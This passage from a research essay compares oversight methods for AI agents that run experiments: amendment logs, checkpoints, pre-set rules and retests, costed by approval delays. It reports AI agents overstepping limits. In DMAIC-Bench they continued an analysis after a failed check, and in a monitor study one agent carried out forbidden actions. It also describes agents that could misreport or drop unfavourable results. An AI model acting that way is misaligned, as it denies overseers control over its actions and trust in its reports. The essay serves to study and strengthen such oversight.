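Another registered rule ended a study. The programme had tried to repeat its main findings on a second set of programming tasks, and six of them had come out reversed. But the agent had given the models garbled test code, and its first repair garbled some of it again. A clean third run reproduced five of the six reversals. The registered criterion required all six, so Dong closed the study after spending about $82 and published no result from it. Dong leaves open whether a better rule would have allowed reporting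 the five.

### Between three and 21 rounds of review

Each report needed three to 21 rounds of review. On one day GPT-6 Astra refused five reports, and getting them approved took 31 more rounds. In the main study and the eight smaller ones whose rounds Dong describes, the second-to-last round always found something substantive. An approval therefore shows only that one more reading found nothing serious. Many later objections were to repairs the agent had made to satisfy earlier ones.

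The reviews corrected some numbers. In one study the agent's software had misread the stored results, and the agent had to recalculate every comparison between auditors from different model families. In another, the agent had wrongly excluded a program, and including it changed the main result from 9 of 31 to 9 of 32. But most refusals were about wording. Dong considers the reviews reliable for recalculating figures but not for interpreting them.

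Each request also told the reviewer the claimed result before the review began. Dong tried withholding the result for a report that had already been through six rounds of review, and the reviewer found six new problems. But the request listed two files that contained the result, so the trial cannot show that hiding it helps.

CrossAudit's own rules would have sent these disputes to a person much sooner. A person who read the fourth refusal might have settled a question of wording in minutes, though twenty-one rounds between two models may take little human time.

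### The wrong program, 384 times

Neither the automated checks nor the reviewer caught the programme's strangest error, which occurred in a study of 32 defective programs. The study tested whether auditors diagnose a defect more often when someone adds a missing rule to the task description. The auditor was to read each program four times with the original description, four times with the added rule, and four times with irrelevant text of the same length, for a total of 384 readings.

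The auditor saw the wrong program in 384 readings because the agent's software looked up programs by problem, and a problem could have two different programs. Every automated gate passed, because the gates checked that the code was identical under all three descriptions, and all three showed the same wrong program. The agent noticed the fault only while reading a sheet of answers to mark, when it saw that a supposedly defective program returned exactly the value that its tests were said to reject.

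The checker in *LoopTitan* has a similar weakness. It can find undeclared differences between runs and settings that disagree with the specification, but it cannot find a fault that every run shares and the specification does not mention. In the running example, the executor could confirm that both arms had received the same 400 scenarios without noticing that the scenarios came from an old file.

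Checks of this kind need a reference from outside the experiment. In the auditing study, a script could have run each program against its tests just before showing it to the auditor, since a defective program has to fail them. In the running example, the plan could contain the hash of the scenario file. Someone should also read a few complete examples before the main runs begin, because the agent found the wrong program by reading rather than by comparing files.

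### What each project left to trust

The two projects applied their main safeguards at different stages. The *LoopTitan* researchers had to approve a change to a study's comparison before it took effect, unless they delegated the decision. In Dong's programme, the same agent designed the studies, ran them, wrote the marking rules and served as one of the raters, all while knowing the hypotheses. The independent check was GPT-6 Astra's review of the finished report. A reviewer at that stage can correct the claims but can't fix a poorly designed measurement.

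GPT-6 Astra was not fully independent either. The programme measured its performance as an auditor, and it was also one of the two raters who classified the missed defects. In the study of added rules, an amendment removed it from one rating task for this reason but kept it as a marker and as the reviewer. Dong acknowledges the inconsistency and advises readers to treat GPT-6 Astra's rankings against other auditors as self-assessment.

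Dong's account lists many errors partly because the programme had many chances to find them, so the length of the list does not mean that the programme was worse run. It held repeated reviews, and two of its studies required reading every flag on supposedly clean items. The errors each programme reported also reflect its type of work. In model training, many possible errors are settings that a program can compare with a specification. In a study of auditors, the mistakes often concerned what a question meant or whether an item was really free of errors, and finding those usually required a reader.

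Outsiders can check the first project more easily. The *LoopTitan* researchers released their run records and the discussions behind their decisions, which are in Chinese. Dong plans to release the plans, amendments and reviews with a later version of the paper, so for now readers must rely on Dong's description. Researchers can also have to trust their own agents. Fujimura told research agents not to read the files of earlier runs, but no access control prevented them from doing so.

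Some of the evidence in Dong's programme no longer exists. In one study, a rater's original answers, its instructions and the log of its run were saved only in a session's temporary files. A reviewer pointed this out, but the files were gone before the agent fixed the problem, so nobody can now check the rater's labels.

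## Oversight preserved and time lost under each method

A person who reviews a change before it takes effect, as in *LoopTitan*, can prevent a mistake, but the executor has to wait. Reviewing only the finished report, as in Dong's programme, avoids the wait but may come too late. The four methods strike this balance differently:

| | Adaptation rule | Amendment log | Checkpoint | Exploratory label and retest |
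|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides before the change takes effect | Yes, when approving the plan | No | Yes | No |
| A person can trace the change afterwards | Yes | Yes, if someone noticed it | Yes, if the laboratory keeps the request and answer | Only with a log |
| The false-positive rate stays known | Yes | Only if the change was blind or a method such as the conditional error covers it | Same as for a log | Not for the first result, but yes for the retest |
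| Work beforehand | Most: writing, coding and simulating the rule | Little: a template and timestamps | Some: naming approvers and blocking unapproved runs | Little: setting aside data or money for the retest |
| Delay per change | None | Minutes | Hours | None at first, then the length of the retest |
| Main way it fails | Something happens that nobody foresaw | Nobody reads it in time | The approver agrees without examining the request | The summary omits the label, or nobody runs the retest |

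The adaptation rule looks best for events that the researchers foresaw, since it provides all three kinds of oversight without delay. It doesn't work for other events.

Only a checkpoint lets a person decide on an unforeseen change before it takes effect. It also loses the most time of any method, and it does not lower the false-positive rate.

Every experiment should have a log, because keeping one takes little time and the other methods depend heavily on it. Deciding which changes should also stop the run is harder.

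### What a stop costs

A simple estimate of the time lost is

$$L = nW - U$$

where $n$ is the number of changes that stop the run, $W$ is the average wait for an answer, and $U$ is the useful work that the executor completes during the waits.

Suppose the executor in the running example needs 15 minutes to run, grade and analyse 50 scenarios per arm. (In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, an agent's analysis also took about 15 minutes, and cost $1.68.) The planned experiment then takes two hours. If the laboratory runs 20 such experiments in a row, with one proposed change in each, it loses the following number of hours:

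| Share of changes that stop the run | Stops | Reply in 4 hours | Reply in 12 hours | Reply in 12 hours, with 2 hours of other work per wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 8 | 24 | 20 |
| 25% | 5 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 120 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | 80 | 240 | 200 |

The experiments take 40 hours, not counting time spent waiting for replies. If each reply takes four hours, stopping for half the changes doubles the total to 80 hours. Stopping for only one change in six has the same effect if each reply takes until the next morning.

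Nearly all of the wait passes before the lead researcher opens the request. If they need ten minutes to judge it, they open it three hours and 50 minutes into a four-hour wait. Even if they answer instantly, but only during an eight-hour working day, requests sent at random times wait 5.3 hours on average. Starting a two-hour experiment at nine in the morning avoids most of that delay and has no drawback.

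Waiting also need not use much computing. *The Agent Board* (2026), a design for coordinating agents, has an agent post its question and shut down until the answer arrives. This takes two calls to the model however long the wait, whereas an agent that checks for an answer every five minutes makes 48 calls over four hours, each with a longer history to process.

Some stops add no oversight. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested a common arrangement in which an agent hands control to the user whenever it writes a message without taking an action. In 45.5% of runs, the agent stalled because it wrote a message instead of acting, and the user had nothing to add. A laboratory should therefore let a program apply the sorting table instead of treating every pause as a request for approval.

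### Working ahead with the results sealed

The executor could keep working in event B while the lead researcher considers the new grader. All three options in the request need the 200 scenarios per arm that remain in the original plan. Only the recommended option, which tests the new grader on 400 new scenarios per arm, needs another 200. If the lead researcher chooses that option, the whole experiment takes:

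| Work during the wait | Total with a 4-hour reply | Total with a 12-hour reply | Computing wasted if the lead researcher keeps the old grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 hours | 15 hours | None |
| The remaining 200 scenarios per arm | 6 hours | 14 hours | None |
| Those and the extra 200 per arm | 5 hours | 13 hours | 1 hour |

The log entry for event B rules this out, because it excludes answers collected before version 1.1 takes effect. The plan would have to allow provisional runs and count their answers, provided that the executor wrote the new rule before the runs began and nobody could open the answers until the lead researcher had decided. If the lead researcher could see the answers before deciding, they could choose the grader that gave the better result.

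Working ahead saves at most the work that remains, which is two hours here. It does little about an overnight reply.

Whether to risk work that a rejection would waste depends on prices. Let $r$ be the chance of rejection, $v$ the value of having the result an hour sooner, and $c$ the cost of an hour's computing. Approval saves the laboratory an hour. Rejection wastes an hour's computing but no time, because the executor would otherwise have been idle. Waiting is therefore cheaper when $rc$ is greater than $(1-r)v$, or

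$$r > \frac{v}{v+c}$$

If the 800 extra runs take two hours and cost 10 cents each, computing costs $40 an hour. If an hour's delay also costs the laboratory $40, waiting for a decision is cheaper only when the chance of rejection exceeds 50%. For a training run on 1,000 processors at $2 an hour each, where an hour's delay costs $200, that threshold falls to 9%. If the rejection rate were 39%, as it was for the coding agent's plans, the laboratory should start the extra runs before the decision but hold the training run until approval.

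This calculation assumes that the laboratory pays only for the computing it uses. If it has already paid for the processors and has no other work for them, waiting leaves them idle and working ahead costs nothing extra.

Provisional work also puts pressure on the approver, because a finished experiment is harder to reject than a proposal. Sealing the answers prevents anyone from noticing a second fault in them until the approver decides. The method is unsuitable for anything the executor cannot undo, such as a measurement that destroys its sample.

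### How often to ask for confirmation

The model that Zhou and colleagues used to schedule checks assumes that an error spoils every later step until someone corrects it. If the person last confirmed step $i$, and every step takes the same time to check and redo, the expected time to finish with the next check at step $j$ is

$$T(i,j) = a + P\,T^*(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q_m\Big[(m-i)\,d + f + (j-m+1)\,e + T^*(m-1)\Big]$$

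Here $a$ is the time to confirm the work, $P$ is the chance that all steps since $i$ are correct, and $q_m$ is the chance that the first error is at step $m$. If there is an error, the person spends $d$ inspecting each step up to it and $f$ explaining the correction, and the agent spends $e$ redoing each step from the error onwards. $T^*$ is the shortest expected time from a given point onwards. A program starts at the last step and works backwards to find the best place for each check.

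In the test, simulated agents performed 8 to 16 steps, with a success rate of 87.5% to 93% per step. The model's schedule cut total time by about 29% when errors occurred early and about 2% when they occurred in the middle, but added 4.5% when they occurred late.

The participants were sitting at the screen, so a check took seconds. In the running example, an extra check would mean waiting four hours for a reply and would prevent at most two hours of repeated runs. Unless faults were frequent, the best choice under the model would be not to check before the end.

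But the result for early errors supports the plan to check the first ten scenarios per arm. The executor runs 50 scenarios per arm every 15 minutes, so it finishes the first ten in three minutes, when whoever approved the plan is probably still at their desk. Zhou and colleagues also suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### What amendments cost in clinical trials

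A paper from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), analysed 950 trial plans and 2,188 amendments from 16 companies. It found that 76% of the plans had at least one amendment, up from 57% in 2015. The average number of amendments per plan rose from 2.1 to 3.3. An amendment took an average of 260 days from the time someone identified the need for it to the last approval.

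The direct cost is also high. Applied Clinical Trials' *Acknowledging Cycle Time Impact from Protocol Amendments* (2016) reports medians of $141,000 for a mid-stage trial and $535,000 for a late-stage one, from a Tufts sample of 52 plans. WCG's *Protocol Amendments in Practice* (2026), a slide deck from a trial services company, cites a Tufts figure of nearly $1 million and three extra months for a typical late-stage amendment. Some of that time may be due to the trials themselves, because amended trials tend to be larger and more complex.

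Only some of these delays have a counterpart in experiments on language models:

| In a clinical trial | In an experiment on language models |
|---|---|
| Ethics committees and regulators in several countries approve the change | One named person approves it, usually within hours |
| Hospitals work under different versions of the plan for 215 days on average | Machines could run different versions, but the launching program can prevent this by checking the plan's hash |
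| Staff ask participants to consent again | No counterpart unless people take part |
| Hospitals revise budgets and contracts | The laboratory may need a larger computing budget |
| Staff recruit and follow more patients | The executor runs more scenarios in hours, or trains another model over days or weeks |

Work continues through most of a trial's 260 days. *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2023) reports that fewer than 2% of amendments paused recruitment or halted the trial, because hospitals usually carry on under the old version. An executor can also carry on under the old plan when its work will count whatever the decision, as with the remaining 200 scenarios per arm in event B.

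The WCG slides also show that few departures from the plan go through approval. Late-stage trials that finished between 2023 and 2025 averaged 3.4 substantial amendments and 296 deviations, and faster approval would not reduce the deviations.

### Other ways to lose less time

**Batching requests.** Suppose five experiments run side by side and each produces a request in the evening. If the lead researcher answers all five the next morning, the laboratory loses one night instead of five. The researcher can also see whether every change favours the same arm. But an early request waits longer, and a weak change may pass unnoticed among good ones. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* notes that one submission can contain several changes, so trials have this risk too. The lead researcher should read the requests together but decide on each separately.

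**Continuing the unaffected arms** would not help in event B, because the grader marks both arms. But if the laboratory were comparing three new training methods and found a fault in one, the other two could continue alongside the current method. When the third resumed, it would need fresh runs of the current method for comparison, since the grader's provider might have updated the model in the meantime. If the third had 200 scenarios left, it would need up to 200 extra runs.

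*Relic* (2026), which describes an organisation of AI agents, suggests a broader version in which agents continue reversible work and wait only before irreversible actions. The people evaluating the system found that other agents kept working while the evaluators were still reading, whereas pausing everything slowed the whole organisation to human speed. This approach gives up some control, because other work may already depend on the disputed change by the time a person decides.

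**Approving classes of change in advance.** In *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a person authorises certain classes of risk before the work starts, but high-risk confirmations and requests for permission always go to a person. Routine changes therefore don't have to wait for approval. The laboratory no longer judges each case, so it needs to define the class precisely. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* may repeat or exclude certain failed measurements if it leaves a note. Unless the plan defines failure exactly, an agent with that freedom could exclude unfavourable results.

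Permissions also tend to be broader than they look. Anthropic reports that about half of its coding agent's active command-line users had written rules letting the agent run some commands without asking for approval. Most of these rules allowed it to run almost any code.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that lack some information and can either search for it or ask a person who is only sometimes available. An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one example, giving the agent one extra unit of work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%. This saves the laboratory time but takes more of the person's attention. In simulations with three or four tasks, the paper's method for coordinating questions had an average modelled cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules.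 The model assumes that every answer is correct, so it cannot show whether busier people make worse decisions.

Adding reviewers can shorten the wait without reducing the number of checks. *Streamlining R&D permission for substantial amendments to oncology clinical trials* (I'Anson, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes a London hospital trust that divided the work of collecting approvals among its research units. The average time to approve an amendment fell from 41 days to 18. But the pilot lasted only seven weeks, and earlier approvals had taken up to 130 days, so the new average may leave out slow amendments that were still waiting.

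### Matching the methods to the experiment

For a cheap experiment that the laboratory can repeat, the best combination is a log, an exploratory label and a retest. In event B, the executor would regrade the first answers, finish the original 400 scenarios per arm in another hour and label the result exploratory. A person would then approve a new plan, and a fresh session would run 400 new scenarios per arm in two hours for $80. This relaxes the sorting table by letting the executor change the grader without approval, but only for a result that nobody will treat as confirmed. The laboratory must limit and report the retests, because each one is another chance of a false positive.

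An expensive training run needs more preparation, because the laboratory may never be able to afford a retest to confirm an exploratory result. Before launch, the researchers should write rules for foreseeable events, such as crashes, budget limits and early stopping, and get the plan approved. If an unforeseen change is needed, the executor should save the model's state and wait for someone on call. The pause need not affect the experiment. In a short test of the *LoopTitan* software, a run that stopped after four training steps and then resumed for four more ended with exactly the same weights as an uninterrupted run of eight.

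If a safety decision rests on the result, such as whether to release the model trained by the new method, the laboratory should use all four methods. It should set rules in advance for foreseeable changes, log everything, and have a separate team repeat the main test on new scenarios. It should also stop before any unforeseen change to the outcome, grader, test or comparison until someone with no stake in the result approves it. The delay from stopping is easy to justify. If a false claim of safety would cost $1 million, a stop that reduces its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1,000, which would cover 25 hours of delay at $40 an hour. The true cost could be far higher and fall on people outside the laboratory.

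### If the executor may misreport

This advice assumes that the executor reports what it did. If it might not, its own log and any label it chooses go from preserving the most oversight for the time lost to being the least reliable methods. The laboratory would then need records from outside the executor, and a program that sorts the changes without relying on the executor's description.

An adaptation rule is the strongest method for foreseeable changes if a separate monitor applies it. Checkpoints are the second strongest, but only if the launching program enforces them. The agent running the experiment may not stop even when it reports a problem accurately. In one case from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, all 13 agents correctly reported that a check on the measurements had failed, but continued the analysis when they should have stopped. When the instructions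 explicitly allowed them to stop, only two did.

Enforcement outside the agent can greatly reduce violations. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that recorded an agent's actions without relying on the agent's own account of them. It caught 89% of 120 requests that would have broken a user's restriction. When the researchers used it to block actions, the share of forbidden effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%. Monitoring research amendments would require harder judgements, such as whether a new grader measures deception.

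A retest becomes more valuable as trust in the executor falls, because a second team can run it without relying on the first report. But that team must not reuse the executor's grader unchecked, because any error in it would recur on the new scenarios. The team should build its own grader from the plan's definition of deception and compare both graders on the same stored answers.
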